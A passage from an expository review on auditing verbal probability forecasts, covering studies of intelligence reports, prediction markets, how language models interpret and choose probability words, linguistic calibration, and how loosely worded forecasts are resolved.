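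Even the choice between "will" and "will not" affects measured discrimination. Suppose a document gives ten central banks an 80% chance of cutting rates, and eight of them cut. Every forecast has the same probability, so discrimination is zero, and the Brier score is 0.16. If the document instead gives five of the banks, four of which cut, a 20% chance of *not* cutting, it has five forecasts of 80%, of which four came true, and five of 20%, of which one came true. Discrimination rises to 0.09, although the document's opinions are the same. The Brier score stays at 0.16 because the outcome variance rises by the same amount.

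This makes it risky to compare discrimination across audits. From the counts in the table, the Brier score of the American documents is about 0.237 − 0.059 + 0.018 = 0.196. Discrimination offsets a quarter of the outcome variance, compared with three quarters in the Canadian audit. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, had the same worry about "apple-orange comparisons" when Mandel and Barnes compared the Canadian results with earlier work.

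Selective reporting could plausibly explain much of the difference, but Lehner and colleagues did not test this by looking at what the authors had left out. Averaging readers' estimates also makes forecasts less extreme. If two readers take a statement to mean 100% and a third takes it to mean 85%, the auditor records 95%. The authors may also have known less than the Canadian analysts did. The Canadian key judgments are also short and selective, yet they scored as well as the other Canadian forecasts, which is evidence against selection as the whole explanation.

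Calibration is less vulnerable to this problem. A well-calibrated author should remain calibrated on the published forecasts if they choose what to publish before the outcomes are known, based on how likely or important each event seems. Dawid's theorem places the same condition on an auditor who picks a subset of days. Publishing only forecasts that later came true would violate this condition, but these documents appeared before the outcomes were known.

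An auditor can learn something about forecasters from the subjects they choose. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, a difference the Brier score doesn't measure. For documents, Lehner and colleagues suggest writing one list of well-defined questions and having readers infer each document's answer to every question. An auditor can then compare the documents' errors and discrimination fairly, because all of them are assessed on the same questions.

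### Readers who may have known the outcome

Readers inferred probabilities for eleven of the fourteen documents years after publication. A reader who remembers that an event happened may read too much confidence into the text, which would make the document look more accurate. To check for this, Lehner and colleagues had the same readers assess three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 in March of that year, before most of the events could happen.

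| Documents | Scored events | Average reading for events that happened minus average for those that did not | Mean absolute error | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read after the outcome | 135 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Stratfor, read after | 59 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Stratfor, read before | 52 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Hindsight should have made the later readings look better, but they were worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and about as well calibrated, which is mildly reassuring. But 14 of the 23 events that did not happen in the "before" group came from a single forecast about Sudan, to which readers gave an average probability of 7.5%. That group's better separation may be due more to this document than to the absence of hindsight. A stronger test would compare readers who know the outcomes with readers who don't, using the same text.

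### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) used inferred probabilities to compare the forecasts in intelligence reports with those of an internal prediction market run by the American intelligence agencies. Analysts in this market use points to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price of a share serves as the market's probability for the event. The market had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom took part regularly.

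The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 classified reports, each the consensus of analysts from several agencies. They wrote 71 of the questions precisely and left 28 vague. In a fictional example of the precise wording, a report says that one group "might seek to confront" another's militia and that this "could prompt a violent response". The matching question asks whether, before a fixed date, clashes between the groups will kill at least 100 of their members within a week, including at least ten on each side. A reader has to infer the probability of this from a passage that gives no number of deaths.

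Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports served as readers, though no question had all five and most had two or three. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in a fixed order:

1. the reader's own forecast, before reading the report;
2. the probability that the report implied;
3. the probability that the report implied in light of events since its publication;
4. the reader's own forecast again.

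The inferred probabilities had a mean absolute error of 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market's prices on the same days. The market's prices were more accurate on both precise and vague questions.

Stale information seems to explain at most a small part of the gap. The market did have later information, since its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If that explained its lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it was largest for the shortest delays (0.170) and almost vanished for delays of more than 50 days (0.017). Letting readers take current events into account reduced their error only to 0.394.

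The reports' forecasts were also badly calibrated as the readers understood them. Of the 24 events that readers put at 60% to 80% on average, only eight happened, and of the 22 they put at 40% to 60%, only two did. The calibration error was 0.097 for the reports and 0.047 for the market, compared with 0.018 for the fourteen documents in the earlier study. Stastny and Lehner had no obvious explanation, but suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

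The rewording may be partly responsible. The earlier study kept the documents' wording, and 61% of its events happened. Here, about 18 of the 99 events happened, perhaps because a rise in tension is more likely than a clash that kills 100 people in a week. But precise wording cannot be the whole cause, because readers' errors were slightly larger on the vague questions (0.427) than on the precise ones (0.412), and the market, whose participants could read the exact criteria, also expected too many events.

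Readers often disagreed widely about what the reports implied. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their numbers differed by 50 percentage points or more. Lehner and colleagues (2010) treat very divergent readings as evidence that a forecast was "largely meaningless". By that standard, the reports contained no usable forecast for about a quarter of these questions, though a question may be at fault if it asked about something the report did not address.

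The reports may still have been useful for their reasoning. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the probability that the report implied, and 32 of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate. When readers moved towards the report, their forecasts improved in 72 cases and got worse in 81. Stastny and Lehner suggest that readers sometimes learned enough from the analysis to reject its conclusion. The readers had also just considered recent events, which may explain some of the improvement.

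### Mandel's objection

Mandel doubted that the inferred probabilities measured the reports at all. Readers had to state their own forecast, then put it aside and extract an exact probability from a long document that might not contain one. Mandel thought it psychologically implausible that they could do this, since even judges struggle to disregard inadmissible evidence. The easiest answer would be a number close to their own forecast.

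Across all readings, the correlation between readers' own initial forecasts and the probabilities they inferred from the reports was 0.52. Readers who forecast more accurately themselves also tended to infer more accurate probabilities. Their average Brier scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.98, though there were only five readers. Average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so a different choice of readers could have made the reports score much better or worse.

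The table combines Stastny and Lehner's absolute errors with Mandel's Brier scores. The last two rows show roughly what two simple rules would have scored, given that 18 of the 99 events happened.

| Source of the forecast | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the report | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Inferred from the report and current events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Reader's own forecast, before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
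| Prediction market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| 18% for every question | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0% for every question | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, although each reader worked alone. This undermines the explanation that the market won because it pooled many opinions. Mandel adds that the government presumably assigned the reports to people who knew the subjects better than the readers did, so it is odd that faithful readings should score worse than the readers' own guesses. Mandel thinks the readers mixed their beliefs into the readings and added noise when they tried to correct for this.

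Mandel also gives a score of 0.150 for the forecasts readers made after reading and calls them marginally better than the market. The 0.150 figure needs checking because the standard deviation printed beside it, 0.355, is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average.

Someone who answered 0% to everything would have had a far smaller absolute error than the market, because absolute error is not a proper score and rewards extreme answers when few events happen. Brier scores are a fairer test, and on them the market seems to have had little or no advantage over someone who assumed that dramatic events were rare. This comparison is rough, because Mandel's averages count a question once for each reader. The inferred probabilities did no better than saying 50% every time.

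### The reply

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, argue that a high correlation is not evidence of bias. Suppose someone forecasts next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies another forecast from a weather website. The two forecasts will be highly correlated because both have warm summers and cold winters, even though the person copied the website's forecast exactly.

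As a baseline, they therefore used the correlation between one reader's own forecasts and the probabilities another reader inferred. One reader's beliefs cannot directly influence what another infers, so this correlation should reflect only the shared events. It averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when the forecasts and inferred probabilities came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these numbers is about 0.12, so they attribute very roughly 12% of the variance in the readings to readers' own beliefs. However, the across-reader correlations in their published table average about 0.31, which would reduce the share to 9%.

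Stastny and Lehner had also found, in their original paper, that readers' own forecasts had a modest effect on the probabilities they inferred. A reader's own forecast and inferred probability fell on the same side of the average reading for the question in 61% of cases, whereas 50% would suggest no influence.

But neither test can detect the effect of a belief that all the readers share. Suppose a report implies a 60% chance of a coup, but all the readers have followed the same news and think the chance is 20%. If each lowers their reading of the report to 45%, every reading is contaminated, yet comparing the readers won't show it. Across many questions, this contamination also raises the correlation between one reader's beliefs and another's readings. Subtracting Lehner and Stastny's baseline therefore removes some of the bias they meant to measure, so their estimate is probably too low.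 Mandel's correlation is too high as a measure of bias, because it includes all the agreement that comes from the events themselves.

Lehner and Stastny also argue that they measured the reports as readers understood them. Mandel assumes that a report has a correct probability that readers may get wrong, but they reply that an author who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind. On this view, readers' beliefs would not invalidate the result even if they strongly influenced it, and might help to explain it, since policymakers have beliefs too.

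This is a reasonable target for an audit, but if a reader's prior opinion shapes the reading, a bad score reflects both the reader and the author. The five readers would also have to resemble the people who use the reports, and policymakers do not normally write down a forecast just before opening a report. Lehner and Stastny acknowledge that they have no evidence on whether the same reader would infer the same number twice. They also do not answer Mandel's finding that individual readers matched the market.

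The study still supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that these reports, as five analysts understood them, were a worse guide to 99 specific questions than the market was. It does not establish that the people who wrote the reports had worse judgment than the market, or that the market did better because it pooled opinions. Mandel's objection applies less to the 2012 study, because its readers never gave their own forecasts first. The 2012 study also provides better evidence that several readers can agree on what a document implies, at least when the events are described in the document's own words.

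In Mandel's preferred comparison, analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions as the market, with one group using the seven official phrases and another using numbers. This would avoid inferring forecasts from whole reports, but it requires the analysts' cooperation. For existing documents, an auditor can at least collect personal forecasts from people other than the readers, or from the readers only after they have finished their readings. Lehner and colleagues also recommend including some readers who know little about the subject, to measure how much knowledge of it changes the readings. Having the same people reread some documents weeks later would provide the missing evidence on consistency.

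## Experiments on how language models use and read probability words

The American audits needed several people to read each document, which limited one study to 14 documents and the other to 41 reports. A language model could read thousands. A model may also be the advisor under audit. An auditor who uses a model as a reader needs to know what probability it infers when someone else writes "likely", while one who tests a model's own advice needs to know how often the claims it calls "likely" are right. A model could read the word as 70% in other people's texts and still be right 90% of the time when it uses the word itself.

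### How models read a phrase on its own

Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models 11 phrases without a surrounding sentence and asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each. They repeated each question ten times per model and compared the averages with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled. The models' averages followed the same order as the human averages and almost exactly matched them for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

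The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. For most other phrases, the models gave somewhat higher numbers than people. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people, so the models put these two words about five points higher on average. For an auditor who wants to reproduce human readings, a five-point error adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score, but the 14-point error for "possible" adds 0.02.

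Asking a model to explain its number usually made its answers more consistent, but it made different models disagree more. It also caused some errors. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a high probability. GPT-OSS-20B once put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing. An auditor who averages a few model readings should therefore check the outliers before including them.

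Models differ widely on the test that converts a number into a phrase and back. The table gives the average distance between the original and final numbers for some of the models and for a rule that ignores the question.

| Model or rule | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.7 |
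| Answering 50 every time | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable because a phrase covers a range of numbers. GPT-5.4's error was 5.0 points. It returned only nine different numbers, so its error would have been at least 2.8 points even if it had used them perfectly. Four small models did worse than always answering 50 would have done. Small models are cheap enough to run on thousands of documents, but these results suggest that an auditor should test one in this way before relying on it.

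Petridis and colleagues used only one wording of each prompt, and their human averages come from decades-old studies. Part of the difference between models and people could therefore come from the prompt wording or from changes in how people use the phrases.

### When the model has its own opinion

A model that reads forecasts for an audit may already have an opinion about the real events they describe. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether such opinions affect how models interpret probability phrases. They first showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought the statement was. Nobody could know whether Maria's boss had two pets, so the answers should reflect only the phrase.

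Ten models then read the same kind of sentence, and seven agreed with the group better than individual people did. Gemini's answers matched those of a randomly chosen person about 25% of the time, while two people's answers matched about 18% of the time. The models varied less than people and tended to give the most popular answer, which is the best way to agree with a random person, so Gemini's higher rate does not mean that it understood the sentences better. For the same reason, a panel of models will probably understate how much human readers would disagree about a forecast.

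Belem and colleagues next replaced the unknowable statements with true and false trivia, such as a claim about the capital of Peru. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement should not have mattered. But the six models that agreed best with people gave numbers 7.0 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People's readings also shifted, but much less. On another 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a clear difference, of 6 to 17 points.

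A model that knows the outcomes could make a bad forecaster look good if that knowledge affects how it reads probability words. Suppose an author calls 100 events "possible" and half of them happen. Converting the word to 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25 and no discrimination. A model whose readings differ by 7 points depending on the outcome might read the word as 53.5% for the events that happened and 46.5% for the rest, which would lower the Brier score to 0.216. With a difference of 49.5 points, the score would fall to 0.064, and the author would seem to have excellent foresight, though all of the apparent skill would come from the model's knowledge of the outcomes.

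If a model's training data ended before the events, it doesn't contain the outcomes, but the model's own predictions can still affect how it reads a forecast. If those predictions are good, its readings will drift towards what later happens, and the audit will credit the author with some of the model's skill. Mandel raised the same objection to human readers, but it is easier to check with a model. An auditor can keep the sentence and replace the event with one the model has no basis for predicting, as Belem and colleagues did with Maria's boss. If the reading changes, the model's predictions about the original event are a likely cause, though the change of context might also matter.

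The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may separate their own views from the speaker's more reliably. Petridis and colleagues do not test this, because they deliberately left out both the speaker and the statement.

### Choosing a word for a known probability

When a model writes a forecast, it has to estimate a probability and choose a phrase for it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the choice of phrase by supplying the probability. Each prompt described a situation, such as a risk of floods next year or a patient who might have cancer, and listed 100 risk estimates from an imaginary statistical model. The language model had to choose a phrase for how likely the event was and one of seven phrases for how uncertain the estimate was.

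Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' main score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher probabilities, and deducts points for phrases the model never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The next best were two Qwen3 models, at 0.78 and 0.70. Scores did not improve when the models were told the most likely value instead of having to work it out from 100 numbers. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in putting the number into words.

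A model could get the order right and still always choose phrases that are too strong, so they also compared the choices with published ranges for the phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and most of the other models by 24 to 41 points. The models mostly erred by choosing phrases that overstated the probability, though GPT-5.4's average overstatement was only one point.

Petridis and colleagues expected the opposite error. They reasoned that if a model interprets "unlikely" as a higher probability than people do, it will also use the word for higher probabilities, and people will underestimate the risk. Their example is a clinical assistant that calls side effects "unlikely" and leaves the patient too reassured. This reasoning assumes that a word stands for the same probability when a model writes it as when it reads it, which the conversion test supports only for the better models.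 The two studies also tested different models and used different human standards. An auditor should therefore measure the direction of the error for the particular advisor instead of assuming it.

All the models did poorly at describing uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and every model kept to a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". But the task may have been unfair, because the imaginary estimates were all fairly precise. When the probability was near 50%, their typical spread ranged from about 7 percentage points in the least certain cases to under 2 in the most certain. A person might reasonably call all of these "somewhat certain". GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the estimates instead of the sample size. The experiment is still a reason to be wary when an AI advisor adds a confidence level to its forecast, since the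 models conveyed this kind of uncertainty much less reliably than likelihood.

### Whether hedges match the model's own confidence

In ordinary use nobody supplies the probability, so researchers often estimate the model's confidence as Liu and Cohan did, by asking the same question repeatedly and treating fewer contradictions of the first answer as higher confidence. A hedge is faithful if the confidence it conveys roughly matches this estimate. Gal Yona and colleagues proposed this measure of faithfulness in 2024, and Eikema, Ilia and colleagues used it to train models in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025).

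The faithfulness of an answer is 1 minus the gap between the confidence its wording conveys and the confidence estimated from repeated answers. If the wording conveys 90% and half of the repeated answers are consistent with it, the score is 0.6. The researchers group answers by estimated confidence, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and give every group equal weight. With this weighting, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its average gap is about one half. A model that hedges at random also scores 0.5.

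Three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on questions about facts such as who directed a film. Asking them to express their uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. The models added hedges, but the hedges were only weakly related to how consistent their answers were.

Eikema and colleagues then generated training examples from the models' own answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, estimated the confidence in each answer and inserted the phrase that people associate with that level, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%. After training on these examples, the models scored 0.71 to 0.79. One model scored nearly as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it teaches the model to report how consistent its answers are.

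A faithful hedge can therefore be badly wrong. If a model names the same wrong director every time, the method trains it to say that the answer is "certain". Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, also say that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication instead of its knowledge. They tested 24 ways of estimating confidence from a model's visible output, and none was consistently the best across the four models and four question settings. An auditor who wants to use the model's "true" confidence as a standard will get different answers from different methods.

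### Numbers fitted to a model's own record

Duan and colleagues compared a model's wording with whether its answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate what the model believed. They used human surveys to build a table that gives each of 115 phrases a probability, such as 85% for "very likely". They then told the models to use such phrases in their answers to questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and checked whether each answer was correct.

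The algorithm gives every phrase an adjustable value between 0 and 1. If an answer contains several phrases, it averages their values into a single confidence c. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty for that answer is

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

This is the logarithmic score, another proper score. When c is high, a correct answer receives a small penalty and a wrong answer receives a large one. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the values to lower the average penalty over 300 training questions from each set. If every answer contained exactly one phrase, the best value for a phrase would be the share of answers using it that were correct, as in the fitted conversions described earlier.

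Rare phrases have too few answers for a reliable estimate, so a second penalty pulls together the values of phrases with similar spelling. The similarity measure apparently counts shared sequences of three letters, so "likely" is close to "unlikely" and has nothing in common with "probable". This may do little harm because the penalty has a small weight, but a similarity measure based on meaning would be safer.

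Duan and colleagues tested the values on up to 1,000 new questions from each set. They measured discrimination with the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing scores 0.5. For GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the human table scored 0.41, meaning that wrong answers tended to get slightly higher values than right ones. The fitted values raised the score to about 0.6, and in six other comparisons they scored between 0.57 and 0.72. The choice of phrase is therefore a real but weak signal of whether the answer is right.

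Some of the values fitted to GPT-4o on science questions look very odd beside the human ones.

| Phrase | Human table | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The eleven values that Duan and colleagues print for GPT-4o look like ranks or rescaled scores, so an auditor should not copy them as probabilities. All are multiples of 1/31, and they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Read as a probability, the 0 in the last row would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it wrote "likely", which is hard to believe on science exam questions. The 0 may only mean that "likely" had the lowest rank or score.

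The low position of "likely" could still be informative. A model that answers most questions correctly may write "likely" only when something has gone wrong, so the word marks its worst answers. A forecaster is not usually near-certain, so "likely" may be its normal word for events it predicts will happen.

Values fitted to one model worked moderately well for others on the science questions, with results between 0.60 and 0.72. Duan and colleagues conclude that models use these phrases similarly, but not similarly enough for a universal table. In one test, raising the number of training answers from 100 to 500 improved the result from about 0.52 to 0.60, so an auditor with only 100 resolved forecasts might get almost nothing from this method.

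### Scoring a text by its readers' forecasts

All of these methods begin by finding the probability phrases in a text, but an AI advisor can suggest what will happen without using any. It might write that inflation is falling faster than the central bank expected and that two of the bank's governors have called for lower rates. Most readers would conclude that a rate cut is likely, although the advisor never wrote that.

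Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, propose scoring what readers conclude. A person reads a text written by a model and later gives a probability for each possible answer to a related question. The auditor scores those probabilities. A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated. This definition covers phrases, numbers, hints and the order of the argument, because all can affect the reader's forecasts.

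The idea combines two lines of earlier work. Mielke and colleagues (2022) used the term "linguistic calibration" for chatbots whose wording matched the chance that a single claim was right. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers. They labelled each training answer with how often GPT-3 was right on that type of problem, either as a percentage or as one of five levels from "lowest" to "highest".

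The version of GPT-3 that gave percentages was trained on addition and subtraction. It did fairly well on unfamiliar problems with several correct answers, with a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for giving the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than constant confidence (0.153). Lin and colleagues report that words did about as well as numbers. But meaningless names for the five confidence levels worked slightly better than words like "lowest", so GPT-3 may have learned the words as codes and made little use of their ordinary meaning.

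The other line of work comes from decision theory. Band and colleagues draw on a 2021 result by Shengjia Zhao and colleagues, which shows that people with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the average loss from their choices. For example, a doctor whose 60% diagnoses are right 60% of the time can work out which treatment will do the least harm on average. An auditor can then judge a text by the decisions it supports, without having to find a correct number for each probability word.

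Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, to write paragraphs that express how confident it is in their claims. They first sampled many paragraphs on the same subject and had another model summarise them, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often. Llama learned to imitate these summaries. In a second stage, a simulated reader answered a trivia question from each paragraph, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. A probability of 60% gave a reward of −0.51, and 20% gave −1.61. This score is proper, which means that Llama does best on average when its text leads the reader to the true probabilities.

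The resulting texts left both human and simulated readers better calibrated than texts from versions of Llama that the researchers had trained for factual accuracy, and they were at least as accurate. For simulated readers, the improvement also held on science and biomedical questions. Readers were about as well calibrated as with texts from GPT-4, even though GPT-4 got far more of the answers right, so good calibration does not require much knowledge, as with Foster and Vohra's ignorant weather forecaster.

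These results are only partly about prose, because the trained model often gave percentages, which a reader can copy without interpreting anything. In a biography of a racing car designer, it gave "75% confidence" to one claim and "50% likelihood" to another, alongside phrases such as "I am uncertain". Band and colleagues do not report readers' calibration separately for claims without numbers, which is the result an auditor of prose would most want.

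The method also needs questions that the text addresses. Band and colleagues ensured this by turning each trivia question into a request for a paragraph on the same subject. An auditor who applies questions to existing texts will have the same problem Stastny and Lehner had with intelligence reports, because readers have to guess when a passage is vague or doesn't address the question. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew. Belem and colleagues' work suggests that models are not very good at ignoring prior knowledge, though Band and colleagues found that their simulated and human readers agreed closely.

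### Allowing for readers who disagree

Assigning a single number to a phrase hides disagreement between readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead represents the confidence a statement conveys as a Beta distribution over the probabilities, from 0 to 1, that readers would infer from it. The distribution's mean is the average reading, and its concentration is higher when readers agree more closely. "Even chance" and "possible" might have similar means but very different concentrations.

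Yeh and colleagues' system adjusts the wording of a model's finished answer. It estimates the average probability readers would take from the wording, corrects it using the model's past record and looks up phrases that convey the corrected probability. Another model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. On new questions from the same sets, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. The correction also helped when it was trained on one set of questions and applied to another, though the gain varied a lot. Three small language models stood in for readers, each rating a statement three times. Yeh and colleagues checked these ratings against human ones, but if models disagree less than people, the system will underestimate how much readers' interpretations vary.

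Yeh and colleagues also propose a score called Faithfulness Divergence, which measures how much readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning the truth. It penalises a wrong statement most when readers agreed that it sounded confident. The score compares the wording with the correct answer, whereas Eikema and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how well the wording matches the model's own confidence.

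An auditor should be careful with this score, because it is not proper. When readers agree closely on a probability m, it is approximately

(1 − m)/2m if the statement is true, and m/2(1 − m) if it is false

Suppose the true chance is 80%. A text that conveys 80% has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.50, while one that conveys 67% has an expected penalty of only 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.40. The score thus rewards underconfidence. It also gives a smaller penalty when readers disagree, so a model could improve its score by writing "possible" instead of a clearer phrase. Yeh and colleagues present the score as a relative measure for comparing single statements, and it may help to find the most misleading ones. The Brier score of each reader's own forecast is safer for choosing between advisors, because it penalizes disagreement without rewarding vagueness.

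### How people respond to AI hedging

People's trust in an AI answer depends on more than its probability words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models, along with the explanations the models normally give, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' internal confidence was much better calibrated than people's judgments, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy.

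The models were overconfident on these questions, so the gap added to an existing error. Petridis and colleagues note that, in the same work, longer explanations raised people's confidence whether or not the answers were more accurate. A conversion based only on probability phrases would miss this. If an advisor adds three paragraphs of economic background to "a rate cut is likely", the lexicon value stays the same, but the reader's confidence may rise. Scoring readers' forecasts would detect the effect, provided the readers see the whole answer.

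Belem and colleagues cite three studies, including the one by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people judged an answer's accuracy differently when it contained expressions of uncertainty. One of the three, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, found that the exact phrasing affected how much users relied on an AI system. This is encouraging if the hedges carry information, but hedges like those of the untrained models that Eikema and colleagues tested would lead people to trust some answers less for almost no reason.

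Users of a calibrated advisor can therefore still be badly calibrated. Users can also sometimes be better calibrated than the advice, for example if they have learned from experience that an assistant's "very likely" is often wrong and discount it. These experiments mostly measure first impressions, so they provide little evidence about people who have used an assistant for months and seen which of its claims came true.

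### From known answers to forecasts

Most of these experiments use questions whose answers are already known, such as trivia, exam questions and arithmetic. The studies of single phrases are a partial exception. Petridis and colleagues asked for the probability that an event "will happen", and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues described future floods and illnesses, but neither group checked whether any forecast came true. Lin and colleagues named economic forecasts as a case where models would need to convey uncertainty, but they tested arithmetic, where answers are easy to check.

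Uncertainty has a different source in factual questions than in forecasting questions. A model that is unsure who directed a film lacks a fact that a better model would have. No model can be sure in January whether a central bank will cut rates in May, because the bank has not decided. A model that has learned to hedge when it lacks a fact may not hedge enough when it has all the available facts but the outcome is still undecided.

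This also undermines the usual measure of faithfulness. Suppose a model believes that a rate cut has a 70% chance and writes "a cut is likely" every time someone asks. Because its answers never contradict each other, the measure puts its confidence at 100% and scores "likely" as too cautious. Training on that measure would teach the model to write "certain". For forecasts, researchers would need a different estimate of the model's belief, such as a separately stated probability, but that number may not match its prose either.

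Values fitted to correctness also depend on the questions. If a model is right 90% of the time when it writes "probably" on easy trivia, we can infer little from that about its election forecasts. Liu and Cohan found that the link between phrases and confidence weakened even from one set of known-answer questions to another, and the step to forecasts is probably larger. Negative phrases are ordinary and useful in forecasts, as in "a cut is unlikely", but exam answers give little evidence about them because a model rarely offers an answer and calls it unlikely. The training method of Eikema and colleagues did produce such answers, including one that named a director as unlikely to have directed the film.

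Models are also beginning to act as agents, which repeatedly decide whether to gather evidence, check a result or ask for help. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that current calibration tests derive from measures for classification and miss failures in these models. An AI advisor that acts as an agent may search the news before it answers. Its use of "likely" could then depend on what it found and when it stopped looking, and an exam question without a search tool would not test the effect of either.

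## Deciding whether a loosely worded forecast came true

Two outcome raters can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the forecast "tensions will probably escalate" came true, even if "probably" has an agreed numerical meaning.

The clairvoyance test, also called the clarity test, checks whether an event is defined clearly enough to score. An event passes if someone with access to all future information, including every newspaper, instrument reading and technical report, could say whether it happened without asking what the author meant. Wikipedia's *Talk:Clarity test* quotes a 2001 version by Clemen, who credits Howard's work of 1988.

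"The central bank will lower its main policy rate by 31 May" passes the test. "Tensions will escalate" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which tensions, compared with when, and what counts as escalation. The test applies only to the event, so a forecast that passes can still use a vague probability phrase. Real raters may also be unable to judge whether a passing forecast came true, because they have only published records.

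### One forecast and three outcomes

Suppose an advisor writes in January that tensions between two neighbouring countries "will probably escalate". By the end of June, one country has recalled its ambassador. Border clashes have killed four soldiers, down from eleven in the previous six months. A research group that counted hostile incidents on the border has lost its funding and stopped publishing.

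| Resolution criteria for January to June | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Either government recalls its ambassador | Happened |
| Border clashes kill more soldiers than in the previous six months | Did not happen |
| The research group counts more incidents than in the previous six months | Nobody can tell |

All three criteria are defensible. If the auditor reads "probably" as 75%, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.06 under the diplomatic criterion, 0.56 under the military one, and no score under the third. Reading the word as 65% would change either score by at most 0.14. The score of a single vague forecast can therefore depend much more on the criterion than on the probability assigned to the word.

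An auditor can make the choice less arbitrary by showing several readers the original passage and asking which criterion best fits their understanding of it. If the readers split evenly, the forecast has no single outcome, and the auditor needs to use one of the methods for unclear cases described below.

### Lessons from disputed bets

Prediction markets face the same problem with money at stake. On Polymarket, each market has a written rule that defines the event and often lists the sources that settle it. As *Whether Is Not When* (2026) explains, someone proposes an outcome and anyone can dispute it. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA then vote on disputed outcomes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals to UMA are disputed. By comparison, about a fifth of the events in the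 fourteen American documents had no usable outcome. Rules written in advance evidently prevent most disagreements, although some bettors may not bother to dispute a small loss.

One of the largest disputes was over a Polymarket contract on peace between the United States and Iran. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*) and excluded temporary ceasefires (杨, *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*). In June 2026 the two governments announced an interim deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Opponents of a "yes" pointed out that the deal opened the strait for only 60 days. Supporters cited Pakistan's prime minister, who had described an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

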